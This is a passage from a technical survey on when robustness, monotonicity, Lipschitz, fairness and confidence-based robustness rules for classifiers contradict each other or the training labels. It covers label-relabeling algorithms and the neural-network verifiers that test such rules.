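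| Wu and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | not reported |

A network that is robust on an image at radius 8/255 is also robust on it at 2/255, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. If the true robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network at 8/255 is close to 73.71 percent, its robust accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high, and the ceiling is wrong.

The ceiling can hold only if AutoAttack missed about one vulnerable image in five. It implies that the network makes a mistake within 2/255 of at least 32.5 percent of the test images, but AutoAttack found mistakes for only 26.3 percent, even though it searched balls with four times that radius.

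Attacks have overestimated robust accuracy by that much before, but on unusual networks. MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network, scored 75.28 percent on RobustBench until a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10 percent. A network containing a neural differential equation fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, like that of Bartoldson and colleagues, the largest correction on the leaderboard is 0.13 points. The true robust accuracy at 2/255 therefore very likely exceeds the ceiling already, though no attack can prove this.

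The certified figures are not evidence for the ceiling either, even though they have stayed below it. De Palma's verifier spent up to ten minutes on each image and proved the teacher robust on 1.2 percent of them, while AutoAttack failed to fool the teacher on 73.26 percent. For most of the images where the attack failed but the verifier found no proof, nobody knows whether the teacher is robust. The students' training favors functions that a verifier can handle, which narrows this gap to a few points but lowers ordinary accuracy by seven to nine points.

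## Monotonicity rules against labels and against each other

A monotonicity rule can contradict the labels of examples that are far apart, unlike a robustness rule, which contradicts a label only if two differently labeled examples lie close together. One input dominates another if it is at least as high on every feature, and a monotone function never gives the dominating input a lower output. For a feature such as debt, where a higher value should lower the output, the engineer first reverses the sign. If each input is higher than the other on some feature, neither dominates, and the rule doesn't restrict which gets the higher output.

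Two labeled examples form a violating pair if one dominates the other but has the lower label. *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018) describes two students with 22 marks each, one of whom got the higher final grade despite doing no better than the other on any mark. Identical inputs with different labels are also a violating pair, since each dominates the other.

Suppose a bank has decided on six loan applicants, and a rule requires that neither a higher income nor more years in employment may count against anyone:

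| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Years employed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | approved |
| F | 32 | 2 | approved |
| D | 35 | 5 | approved |
| B | 40 | 3 | refused |
| C | 50 | 4 | refused |
| E | 20 | 1 | refused |

The bank refused B and C, although both earn more and have worked longer than A and F. That makes four violating pairs: A–B, A–C, F–B and F–C. D has worked longer than anyone else, so no refused applicant dominates D. E is lowest on both features.

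### Why checking pairs is enough

Rules that compare scores can be compatible in pairs and still contradict each other as a group. This can't happen with labels and a monotonicity rule. If there is no violating pair, some monotone function on the whole input space fits every label, and Takhanov (2007), in *On the monotonization of the training set*, gives one:

f(x) = the highest label among the examples that x dominates

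Where x dominates no example, f(x) is the lowest class. When x rises, it still dominates every example it dominated before, so f cannot fall. f also fits the labels. Each example dominates itself, so f is at least as high there as the example's label. It could be higher only if the example dominated another one with a higher label, and those two would be a violating pair.

This function jumps, but for two classes a continuous score gives the same decisions:

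g(x) = max over approved examples a of [min over features i of (x_i − a_i)]

The inner minimum is at least zero exactly when x dominates a, so g is at least zero exactly when x dominates some approved example. Raising a feature never lowers g. A ReLU network can compute maximums and minimums of linear functions exactly, and Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues list a 1997 architecture built only from these operations. So if two-class labels contain no violating pair, some network fits them and is monotone everywhere. The universal approximation theorems alone could not guarantee this.

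### The fewest labels to change

The violation graph is a conflict graph whose edges are the violating pairs. With two classes, matching finds the fewest labels to change, just as it finds the fewest errors for overlapping balls. The pairs A–B and F–C have no applicant in common, so at least two decisions must change. Two changes are enough, because the bank can either refuse A and F or approve B and C.

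No other pair of changes works, and nothing in the data favors either of these two, but the choice affects new applicants. Someone with an income of 45 and three years of employment dominates A and is dominated by C. The bank has to approve this person if it changes B and C, and refuse them if it changes A and F. Before any correction, neither answer is allowed. *Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification* (Cano, Luengo and García, 2018) describes a monotone nearest-neighbor classifier that picks a class at random in such cases.

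Ties like this can be very common. Stout (2021), in *L0 Isotonic Regression With Secondary Objectives*, gives the example of labels that run 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on as a single feature rises. One label in each out-of-order pair has to change, and either will do, so 40 examples have more than a million optimal corrections. Feelders (2010) extended a relabeling algorithm to compute all the optimal corrections. Pijls and Potharst (2014), in *Repairing non-monotone ordinal data sets by changing class labels*, call a correction optimistic if it keeps high labels when there is a choice, and pessimistic if it keeps low ones. In the bank example, approving B and C is the optimistic correction.

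An engineer can also break the tie by assigning penalties to label changes. *Nearest Neighbour Classification with Monotonicity Constraints* (Duivesteijn and Feelders, 2008) allows a different penalty for each direction of change when there are two classes. If turning a refusal into an approval has a penalty of 3 and the reverse has a penalty of 1, changing A and F totals 2 and changing B and C totals 6. The bank can then see which correction has the lower penalty, but not which decisions were mistakes.

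With three or more classes, the problem is easier than its counterpart for robustness radii, which is NP-hard for deterministic classifiers. Suppose y dominates x but has a lower label, and z dominates y but has a lower label still. Then z also dominates x and has a lower label than x, so x and z also violate the rule. This rules out the ring of five examples, each in conflict only with its two neighbors, that complicates the problem for radii. *Two polynomial algorithms for relabeling non-monotone data* (Feelders, Velikova and Daniels, 2006) describes a minimum-flow algorithm that finds the largest set of labels that can stay, in time at most proportional to the cube of the number of examples.

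A short proof that the answer is optimal divides the examples into chains in which every two examples form a violating pair. At most one label per chain can stay, and by Dilworth's theorem some division has exactly as many chains as the largest number of labels that can stay together. Each example whose label does not stay then gets a new one between the highest label it must not fall below and the lowest it must not exceed, and this range is never empty.

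All this assumes that the classes have a single order from lowest to highest. Takhanov proved that finding the fewest changes becomes NP-hard if some classes are not comparable, for example if they form a tree.

### Fewest changes or smallest total change

Counting changes treats a move from class 1 to class 2 the same as a move from 1 to 5. An alternative is to minimize the total distance that the labels move. Palangetić, Cornelis and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Data Inconsistency with respect to a Fuzzy Relation*, describe a method by Kotłowski and Słowiński that does this by linear programming. With y for the old labels and ŷ for the new ones, the problem is:

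minimize Σ |ŷ_i − y_i|, subject to ŷ_i ≥ ŷ_j whenever x_i dominates x_j

Each constraint compares two labels, with coefficients of 1 and −1, so every corner of the feasible region has whole-number labels. A solver that returns a corner solution therefore never gives a fractional class such as 2.5. Other optimal solutions may be fractional. For example, if approval is 1 and refusal is 0, giving A, F, B and C the label 0.5 changes the labels by a total of 2, the same as either of the whole-number corrections.

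With more than two classes, changing the fewest labels and minimizing the total distance they move can lead to different corrections. Suppose credit ratings must not fall as income rises, but five applicants, from the lowest income to the highest, have ratings of 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1. Lowering the first three ratings to 1 makes the fewest changes possible, but moves the ratings by a total of 9. Giving everyone a 3 changes four ratings but moves them by only 7. Counting changes makes more sense if the errors are clerical, such as swapped files, while total distance is the better measure if raters are usually off by a little.

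### Violation rates in real data

Feelders and colleagues applied the exact algorithm to five datasets:

| Dataset | Comparable pairs that violate the rule | Fewest labels to change | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of cars (AutoMPG) | 0.1% | 7 of 392 | 1.8% |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 2.3% | 53 of 768 | 6.9% |
| Bond ratings | 1.1% | 28 of 256 | 10.9% |
| Breast cancer (Ljubljana) | 6.5% | 41 of 277 | 14.8% |
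| Survival after surgery (Haberman) | 12.3% | 55 of 306 | 18.0% |

The last column gives the unavoidable error, since no monotone function can make fewer mistakes on these labels. The share of violating pairs predicts this error poorly. It is half as large in the bond ratings as in the diabetes data, yet a larger share of the bond labels must change. A simpler algorithm, which relabels one example at a time to remove as many violations as possible, made at most one more change than the minimum on each dataset.

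Another common measure, the share of examples in at least one violating pair, exaggerates the problem. Across the 12 datasets of Cano, Luengo and García, an average of 2.1 percent of all pairs were violating, but 65 percent of the examples were in at least one such pair. One wrong label near the bottom of the range can clash with hundreds of correct ones.

A violation may mean that the rule is wrong rather than the label. Duivesteijn and Feelders tested this by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and counting violating pairs. The fuel economy data, split into two classes, had 21 violating pairs, against an average of 7,717 after shuffling. The surgery data had 1,784, against 2,848, so its labels support the rule only weakly, breaking it nearly two-thirds as often as random ones. Feelders and colleagues also took the direction of each rule from correlations in the same data, so their figures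 may be lower than for rules that experts wrote in advance.

A low number of violations isn't strong evidence for a rule either if the data have many features. For two random examples with d independent features, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/2^d. That is one half for two features, but less than one in 500,000 for 20. Wrong labels then go unnoticed because there are no comparable examples to check them against. Feelders and colleagues generated 500 examples with two classes from a monotone function and changed labels at random, with noise of up to 30 percent. Restoring monotonicity took 113 label changes with two features and only 42 with six. The minimum number of changes is only a lower limit on the number of wrong labels, and with many features it can be far below the actual number.

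### Accuracy after relabeling

Relabeling should help on new data if the rule is true and the violations come from noise. *Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints to Reduce Label Noise* reports that relabeling almost always improved artificial datasets. Results on real data are less consistent.

Duivesteijn and Feelders changed as few training labels as possible to satisfy the monotonicity rule, then used a nearest-neighbor classifier that chooses only among the labels the rule allows. It had a lower error rate than an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier on six of eight two-class problems, but the difference was statistically significant only for house prices in Windsor, where the error rate fell from 26.4 to 20.9 percent. On the surgery data, where the rule was doubtful, the error rate rose from 26.5 to 28.4 percent. The monotone classifier did better on all five problems with more than two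 classes, and the difference was significant on two of them. These tests don't separate the effect of relabeling from that of restricting the predictions.

Cano, Luengo and García got the opposite result. Relabeling reduced the average accuracy of the same kind of monotone classifier from 69 to 52 percent, while a filter that deleted suspicious examples raised it to 71 percent. This is weak evidence against optimal relabeling, because 12 percent of examples still clashed with another after their relabeling, and an optimal relabeling leaves no clashes. Their definition of a violation also treats every feature as monotone, although by their own measure only 2 of the 11 features in the Windsor data rise or fall with the class. After filtering, 37 percent of examples still clashed with another, so the filter's benefit did not come from making the labels consistent.

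Even without relabeling, a monotone classifier may be no more accurate than an unconstrained one. *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy* (Ben-David, Sterling and Tran, 2009) compared classifiers on 15 real datasets and found that those guaranteeing monotone outputs had no meaningful statistical advantage over a majority-based classifier. Often a better reason for the rule is that people need to be able to defend the decisions, as when a bank has to explain why it refused one applicant but accepted another with a lower income.

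### Finding a good monotone classifier from few labels

The methods so far need every label. When an expert has to supply the labels, it would help to find a good monotone classifier and get some idea of the conflict from only a fraction of them. In *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, Tao (2026) shows almost exactly how many labels this takes for two classes.

The best possible classifier is too expensive. Finding it with a probability above two-thirds takes a number of labels proportional to the number of examples n, even with a single feature and even if the lowest possible error is known in advance. Coming within a factor of two is much cheaper, and the algorithm is simple:

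1. Pick a remaining example at random and ask for its label.
2. If the label is "approved", approve every remaining example that dominates it. If it is "refused", refuse every remaining example that it dominates.
3. Set all these examples aside and repeat until none remain.

On average, the resulting classifier makes at most twice as many errors as the best monotone one. If there are no violating pairs, it makes no errors. Among the six applicants, it always makes two errors, the minimum. If A or F comes up before B and C, the classifier approves B and C. If B or C comes up before A and F, it refuses A and F. The algorithm breaks the tie at random, and it never reveals enough labels to show that there was a tie.

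The algorithm needs on the order of w · log(n/w) labels on average, where the width w is the size of the largest set of examples in which none dominates another. With a single feature the width is 1, so the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of n. A more elaborate method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest error with about w/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, and Tao proved that every method needs at least on the order of w/ε² labels to do this.

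Tao also adapted the algorithm to test for contradictions. The test always accepts labels that contain no violating pairs, and it rejects with a probability of at least two-thirds if at least a share ξ of the labels would have to change to remove all violations. It uses on the order of w · log(n/w) labels, plus 2/ξ more. With many features, few examples dominate others, so the width w approaches n and the method saves few labels.

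### Monotonicity rules that cancel each other

Monotonicity rules can also conflict with each other without any labels, but the conflict usually goes unnoticed. If one rule forbids the score to fall as income rises and another forbids it to rise, the score cannot depend on income. A constant function satisfies both rules, so a contradiction appears only when the data contain two people who differ in income alone and have different labels.

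Rules that require equal outputs can have the same effect in a less obvious way. Suppose the score must not fall as income rises and must not rise as debt rises. A third rule requires the same score after income goes up by one unit and debt goes down by one. Then, for income a and debt b:

f(a, b) ≤ f(a + 1, b) ≤ f(a + 1, b − 1) = f(a, b)

The first and last terms are the same, so all three values are equal. The score therefore cannot depend on income or debt, and both monotonicity rules hold trivially.

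An equality rule between two features that both raise the score may be harmless. For example, a bank could treat one year of employment as worth 5,000 of income, so that the score stays the same when an applicant loses one and gains the other. A score that depends only on income + 5 × years, with income in thousands, satisfies this rule and rises with both features. But if another department also sets the value of a year at 10,000, an applicant who gives up a year must have the same score with 5,000 more income as with 10,000 more. The extra 5,000 makes no difference, so a monotone score cannot depend on income. It cannot depend on employment either, because exchanging a year of employment for income must leave the score unchanged.

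Even the harmless version can create new conflicts with labels. Under the first exchange rate, D, with an income of 35 and five years, must get the same score as someone with 40 and four years. C dominates that person but was refused, while D was approved, so C and D conflict even though neither dominates the other. Refusing A and F no longer resolves every conflict, so approving B and C is the only remaining correction that changes just two labels. If a year were worth more than 15,000, C and D would not conflict, and both corrections would work again.

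Such indirect conflicts show up in a graph that has an arrow from input u to input v wherever a rule requires f(u) ≤ f(v), and arrows both ways wherever a rule requires equality. The labels contradict the rules exactly when a path of arrows leads from an example to one with a lower label. If there is no such path, Takhanov's formula still gives a function that fits all the labels and obeys all the rules, with "the examples that x dominates" replaced by "the examples with a path to x". Comparing the examples feature by feature is no longer enough, because the path may run through unlabeled inputs, as it does between D and C.

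An error in a definition can also force a classifier to ignore every feature that has no monotonicity rule. Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues explain that real problems usually have monotonicity rules for only some features, and that the others must stay fixed in a comparison. However, their formula for dominance leaves out the other features instead of requiring them to be equal. If only income and years of employment have rules, then under a literal reading of the formula, two loan applicants who match on both dominate each other and must get the same label, even if they differ in other features, such as the purpose of the loan.

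Strict rules turn these silent cancellations into contradictions. If the score must rise with income, it cannot also be independent of income. In the debt example, the first "≤" becomes "<", so f(a, b) would have to be less than itself. Any cycle in the graph that contains a strict arrow is a contradiction, with or without labels.

Even a single monotonicity rule can be impossible to satisfy if it requires strict increases. A classifier with ten classes can't assign 11 income levels successively higher classes. Numerical scores have the same problem on a computer. Suppose two features and the score all use a number format with N possible values. If the first feature rises one step at a time from its lowest value to its highest, and then the second does the same, the classifier sees 2N − 1 inputs. A score that strictly increases in both features would need 2N − 1 different values, but only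 N exist. In exact arithmetic, the sum of the two features would satisfy the rule. On a computer, the engineer can avoid the problem by requiring a higher score only when a feature rises by some minimum amount.

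## Rules that must hold for every pair of similar inputs

The robustness rules so far apply only around labeled examples. A network in use also receives other inputs, so an engineer may want a rule that covers them all. One such rule, global robustness, requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same class. It conflicts with any two examples that have different labels, however far apart they are and however small ε is.

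### Why only a constant classifier is robust everywhere

If a classifier must give the same class to every pair of inputs within ε of each other, it must give every input the same class. Any two inputs can be connected by a straight line of points spaced at most ε apart. Each point must have the same class as the one before it, so the two inputs must have the same class, even if they are examples with different labels.

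The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54/255 apart in the maximum norm, so a walk between them takes only seven steps at the usual radius of 8/255. No two images are more than 1 apart, so 32 steps are enough to connect any pair. The rule also covers the images along the way, most of which are meaningless blends.

The line doesn't have to be straight. If some input couldn't be reached from the starting point, the reachable and unreachable inputs would form two sets more than ε apart, which is impossible in a connected space. If the possible inputs fall into separate pieces more than ε apart, a classifier can give each piece its own class.

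Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove three propositions about classifiers that take real-valued features and give at least two different answers:

- No such classifier is globally robust, whatever the value of ε.
- Every such classifier has an input at which it is not even locally robust, whatever the value of ε.
- Nobody can certify the robustness of such a classifier.

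In their example, a classifier with one feature switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. At the training example 0.7, it is robust for any radius below 0.0054. At the switching point, it is robust for no radius.

All three propositions depend on counting every point of the feature space as a possible input. The third also depends on a strict definition of certification that requires a guarantee around every input, including those on the decision boundary. It therefore does not apply to a method that certifies only some inputs.

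Proofs of local robustness for a sample of test images don't guarantee robustness for all inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva go further and argue that verifiers in VNN-COMP, an annual competition, are necessarily wrong when they declare networks robust. That doesn't follow, because a proof of local robustness covers every input in one ball, and a decision boundary outside that ball doesn't refute it. Their own classifier, for example, remains robust at 0.7.

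If features are discrete and ε is smaller than the smallest possible change, the rule compares no two different inputs, so every classifier satisfies it. If ε is at least that large, the walk can change one feature at a time, and the propositions hold again. Izza and Marques-Silva tested 13 image classifiers whose units output only two values. For each one, a solver found a counterexample that changed a single pixel value. This result was guaranteed unless one of the networks was constant.

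In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise called resilience, which requires a classifier to be robust at a test example and to withstand attacks on every input in a neighborhood of that example. Each input in the neighborhood must then have the same class as the inputs close to it, so the class must be the same throughout the neighborhood and everywhere an attack could reach from it. If the neighborhood and the attack are measured in the same norm, resilience is equivalent to local robustness with a radius equal to the sum of their radii.

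### Numerical outputs

A similar rule for numerical outputs is less restrictive. Suppose inputs within 0.1 of each other must have outputs within 0.1 of each other. Two points 0.5 apart on a line segment are separated by five steps of 0.1, so their outputs can differ by at most 0.5. A model that follows the rule therefore can't fit labels of 0.2 and 0.9 at those points, though it could fit 0.2 and 0.7. In general, if inputs within ε must have outputs within δ, outputs at two points a distance D apart can differ by at most δ times D/ε, with D/ε rounded up to a whole number. This kind of rule is usually called (ε, δ)-global robustness, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier for it.

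The Lipschitz condition replaces the steps with a limit that is proportional to distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′) for every x and x′

Labels contradict this condition only if some pair of labels does. A theorem by the mathematician Edward McShane guarantees that if every two labeled examples meet the condition, some function on the whole input space fits all the labels and meets it everywhere. With labels y_i at examples x_i, one such function is:

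f(x) = min over examples i of [y_i + L · dist(x, x_i)]

As with the earlier classifier built from distances, moving x by a distance t changes f by at most L · t. At example j, the bracket for j equals y_j, and no other bracket is lower because the condition for each pair requires y_i + L · dist(x_i, x_j) ≥ y_j, so f(x_j) = y_j. If distance is measured in the maximum norm, the formula contains only maximums, minimums and linear functions, so a ReLU network can compute it exactly.

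If the labels contradict the condition, an engineer can raise L or accept errors. With L = 1, the labels 0.2 and 0.9 differ by 0.7 where the condition allows 0.5. Raising L to 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 removes the contradiction. If L has to stay at 1, at least one output must differ from its label by 0.1 or more, and outputs of 0.3 and 0.8 keep both errors at 0.1. With more examples, the largest error can be no smaller than half the largest amount by which any pair's label difference exceeds what the condition allows, and some choice of outputs achieves this minimum.

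Checking pairs may not be enough when a function has several outputs. Let L = 1, and suppose three examples lie at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), each 2 apart in the maximum norm. Their labels are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of Euclidean length 2, so every pair meets the condition. But the input (0, 0) is at distance 1 from all three examples, so its output would have to lie within 1 of all three corners, and the earlier triangle of Euclidean balls showed that no such point exists. Kirszbraun's theorem rules out such cases when both distances are Euclidean.

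### One test for labels, similarity and monotonicity

Similarity rules, monotonicity rules and numerical labels all limit the difference between two values, so one graph can represent them together. Each requirement f(v) ≤ f(u) + c becomes an arrow of length c from u to v. To include labels, the graph has an extra node whose value is fixed at 0. A label y at input u becomes an arrow of length y from this zero node to u and an arrow of length −y from u back to the zero node.

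The requirements contradict each other exactly when the arrows form a cycle with a negative total length. Adding up the requirements around a cycle gives 0 ≤ total length, which is false if the total is negative. If no cycle is negative, we can construct a solution from shortest paths. We add a starting node with an arrow of length 0 to every other node, and give each node the length of the shortest path to it. The shortest path to v can't be longer than the shortest path to u plus the arrow from u to v, so every requirement holds. Subtracting the zero node's value from every node's value then makes the values match the labels. For finitely many inputs, the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds either a solution or a negative cycle, in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of arrows.

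For the labels 0.2 and 0.9, the cycle goes from the zero node to the first point (length 0.2), through five steps to the second point (0.1 each), and back to the zero node (−0.9). These lengths add up to −0.2, so the cycle is negative. Under global robustness, every step has length 0, so any two different labels produce a negative cycle.

The graph can also reveal conflicts between several kinds of rules. Suppose a bank's labels are credit scores:

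| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Years employed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Q | 50 | 4 | 0.6 |
| R | 50 | 5 | no label |

One rule forbids the score to fall as income or employment rises. Another, the similarity rule, lets the score change by at most 0.01 per thousand of income and 0.1 per year of employment. P is labeled 0.8 and Q is labeled 0.6. These labels satisfy the monotonicity rule because neither input dominates the other, and they differ by 0.2, which is within the 0.3 that the similarity rule allows. But R dominates P, so R must score at least 0.8. Q differs from R by one year of employment, so Q must score at least 0.7, which contradicts its label. This conflict appears as a negative cycle from the zero node through Q, R and P, with length 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.1.

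### Individual fairness

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) as a Lipschitz condition on how a classifier treats people. The classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). A task-specific measure d gives the distance between two people, from 0 to 1, and the statistical distance between M(x) and M(y) must not exceed d(x, y). For example, two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 0.1 in their probability of approval.

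If the classifier can't randomize its decisions, two different decisions are at statistical distance 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision. If a chain of people, each less than 1 from the next, connects the whole applicant pool, everyone must get the same decision.

Suppose the measure ignores a protected attribute such as gender. Two applicants who differ only in gender are then at distance 0 and must have the same probability of approval. If one is labeled "approved" and the other "refused", no fair function can fit both labels, so a single such pair proves that the rule contradicts the data. If ten applicants are at distance 0 from each other and seven are labeled "approved", a fair classifier does best by approving all ten, which makes three errors.

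If two applicants differ only in gender in the data but have different labels, this doesn't prove that gender influenced the labels. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* notes that an input only represents an individual. One applicant may have had a reason for refusal that the data don't record. Applicants who match on everything, including gender, can also have different labels. An auditor should therefore check whether labels disagree more often in pairs that differ only in gender than in pairs that match completely.

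*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) also objects that complex systems need more flexible rules than a limit proportional to distance. But changing the shape of the limit can have drastic effects. Suppose outputs may differ by at most the square of the distance between inputs. If a path of length 1 is divided into n equal steps, the output can change by at most n · (1/n)² = 1/n along the whole path, which approaches zero as n grows. So only constant functions satisfy this rule on a connected space, even though it is looser than the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 for inputs more than 1 apart.

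An engineer can also change the labels. *iFlipper* (2022) is designed to flip as few training labels as possible while bringing the total disagreement between similar people below a chosen limit. If the limit is zero, the solution is easy to find. Everyone connected by a chain of similar people needs the same label, so each connected group gets its majority label. But one long chain can then give everyone the same label. Allowing some disagreement avoids this but makes the problem NP-hard. The method therefore approximates the problem with a linear program and guarantees a bound on how many extra labels it flips.

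### Robustness only above a confidence level

Global robustness fails at the decision boundary, where a network's scores are nearly tied. Several researchers therefore require it only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) gives an early version of this rule. If a classifier labels an input malicious with a confidence of at least, say, 0.98, changing features that an attacker can alter cheaply must not make the classifier label it benign. A classifier for Twitter spam accounts that satisfied five global rules had a 5.4 percent lower true positive rate and a 0.1 percent higher false positive rate than an unrestricted one.

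Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define confidence as the highest probability after softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For a threshold κ, their rule is:

if dist(x, x′) ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Under the new rule, a chain of similar inputs from one class to another no longer forces both classes to get the same label, because the chain can pass through low-confidence inputs, where the rule doesn't apply. The rule still conflicts with the labeled data if the network must predict those labels confidently and two examples with different labels are at most 2ε apart, the same condition as for ordinary robustness balls.

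*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) weakens the rule further. Two nearby inputs must have the same class only if the network is confident about both. Inputs that the network confidently assigns to different classes then need to be more than ε apart instead of 2ε.

In their example, the network takes one input x and gives the two classes scores of x and 0. It predicts the first class when x is positive, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is above ln 3 (about 1.1) or below −ln 3. At ε = 1.5, the weaker rule holds because confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The stronger rule fails because the network is confident at 1.1 but predicts the other class at −0.4, which is 1.5 away.

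Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by the margin, the difference between the top two scores. They compute the smallest margin above which a given kind of change never alters a network's prediction. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the highest-margin input whose prediction such a change can still flip. The margin of any input that flips is a lower bound on this threshold, and a mixed-integer solver proves an upper bound.

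With three hours per problem, the average gap between VHAGaR's two limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier. For one MNIST network, VHAGaR found the exact margin above which blacking out a 3-by-3 square at the center can't change the network's classification from "2" to "3".

These thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes no prediction but doubles the smallest safe margin, so margins from different networks aren't directly comparable. Dividing the scores by a large number can push every softmax confidence below the threshold, and the rule then holds only because it no longer applies to any input.

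A threshold near 0.5 raises the opposite problem. A two-class network's confidence is above 0.5 at every input except exact ties. So if the network satisfies the stronger rule at 0.5 on a connected region, it must give the same answer throughout that region, unless its scores tie across a whole strip. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues proved that their networks for predicting income, bar exam results and criminal reoffending were robust above 0.5. Proofs at thresholds this close to 0.5 may only mean that a network's answers barely change with the numerical features. Their credit risk network had counterexamples below 0.7 and was robust above 0.75.

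They also tested fairness by requiring the network to assign the same class to any two people who differ in a protected attribute but are otherwise nearly identical. The network that predicts reoffending, trained on the COMPAS dataset, had counterexamples for ethnicity even above a confidence of 0.99. They report a proof of fairness at a confidence threshold of 0.999, but their approximation of softmax can shift the threshold by at least 0.01. The proof therefore applies to the real network only if 0.999 already includes this margin. Even then, it covers only people whom the network classifies with very high confidence.

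The 2026 verifier uses tighter bounds on the difference between the two outputs and handles larger networks. The last two columns give the lowest confidence threshold at which the verifier proved each rule within two hours. The lowest threshold tested was 0.6.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Confident about one input | Confident about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
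| Particle classification at CERN | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

For activity recognition at ε = 0.01, the verifier found a counterexample to the weaker rule at a threshold of 0.6. In the other cases, it ran out of time or memory at lower thresholds, so the rules may also hold at those thresholds. The radii are tiny compared with the range of most inputs, which is −1 to 1 or −0.5 to 0.5. The ACAS Xu proof covers only encounters in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

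Neither rule protects an input that the network classifies with low confidence, and neither requires confident answers to be correct. The weaker rule also lets an attacker change a confident classification of "dog" to a low-confidence classification of "cat". Athavale, Teuber and colleagues consider this acceptable when someone reviews or rejects low-confidence predictions, but the attack succeeds if the system acts on them.

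### A rejecting class between the others

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds rejection into the classifier itself by adding an output ⊥, which means that the network assigns no class. Any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class, unless the network rejects at least one of them. A strip of rejected inputs at least ε wide then separates the classes. The weaker confidence rule is the same requirement if low confidence counts as rejection, but this network satisfies it by construction.

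The construction needs an upper limit K_i on how fast each score y_i can change as the input moves. If j is the class with the highest score, the score for rejection is:

y_⊥ = max over classes i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j) · r]

The rejection score assumes the worst case within a radius r, in which the top score falls and a competitor rises as fast as their limits allow. Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3, and each can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. At r = 0.4, the rejection score is 3 + (2 + 2) · 0.4 = 4.6, which is below 5, so the network answers. At r = 0.6, it is 5.4, which is above 5, so the network rejects the input.

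If the network accepts an input, no change to that input within r can alter the original network's prediction. Setting r = ε/2 is enough for global robustness, because two accepted inputs within ε of each other have a midpoint within ε/2 of both. The original network must give that midpoint the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson find the limits by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. They train the network with ⊥ as an answer that is never correct, which discourages steep scores. A single global limit can be too crude for a particular network, which may be flat near the examples but steep elsewhere. However, they prove that if limits specific to each example certify a finite set of examples, some other classifier makes the same predictions on them and can be certified on all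 of them with one global limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this classifier.

The results below use Euclidean distance and r equal to the full radius. Tiny-ImageNet is a benchmark of small photographs.

| Dataset | Radius | Correct before rejection | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% |
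| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% |

Conflicts between labels explain very little of the rejection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the unavoidable error at these radii is close to zero. Some of the rejection comes from loose limits. On MNIST at radius 1.58, an attack failed on 81.9 percent of the images, so up to 19 percent of the images may be ones that the network classifies correctly and robustly but still rejects.

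Calzavara and colleagues show how to add rejection to an existing classifier without retraining it. An analysis finds a region where no allowed attack changes the prediction, and the new classifier answers only for inputs in that region. They developed such an analysis for decision trees.

A classifier that rejects every input satisfies the definition of global robustness, so a proof of global robustness means little unless it is reported with the share of real inputs that the classifier accepts. An attacker may also be able to alter an accepted input so that the classifier rejects it, which is a serious problem if the system has to act without waiting for a person.

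The guarantee also depends on correct limits on how fast a score can change. If the software sets these limits too low, it accepts inputs that it should reject. The standard method for computing a layer's stretching factor, power iteration, approaches the true value in steps and may stop below it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier implementations in some circumstances. They wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

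## Group fairness rules that cannot hold together

A group fairness rule requires a classifier's averages to match across two groups, such as men and women. It can hold even when the classifier treats similar people differently, which individual fairness forbids. The best-known group rules conflict with each other, and one of them also conflicts with the labels.

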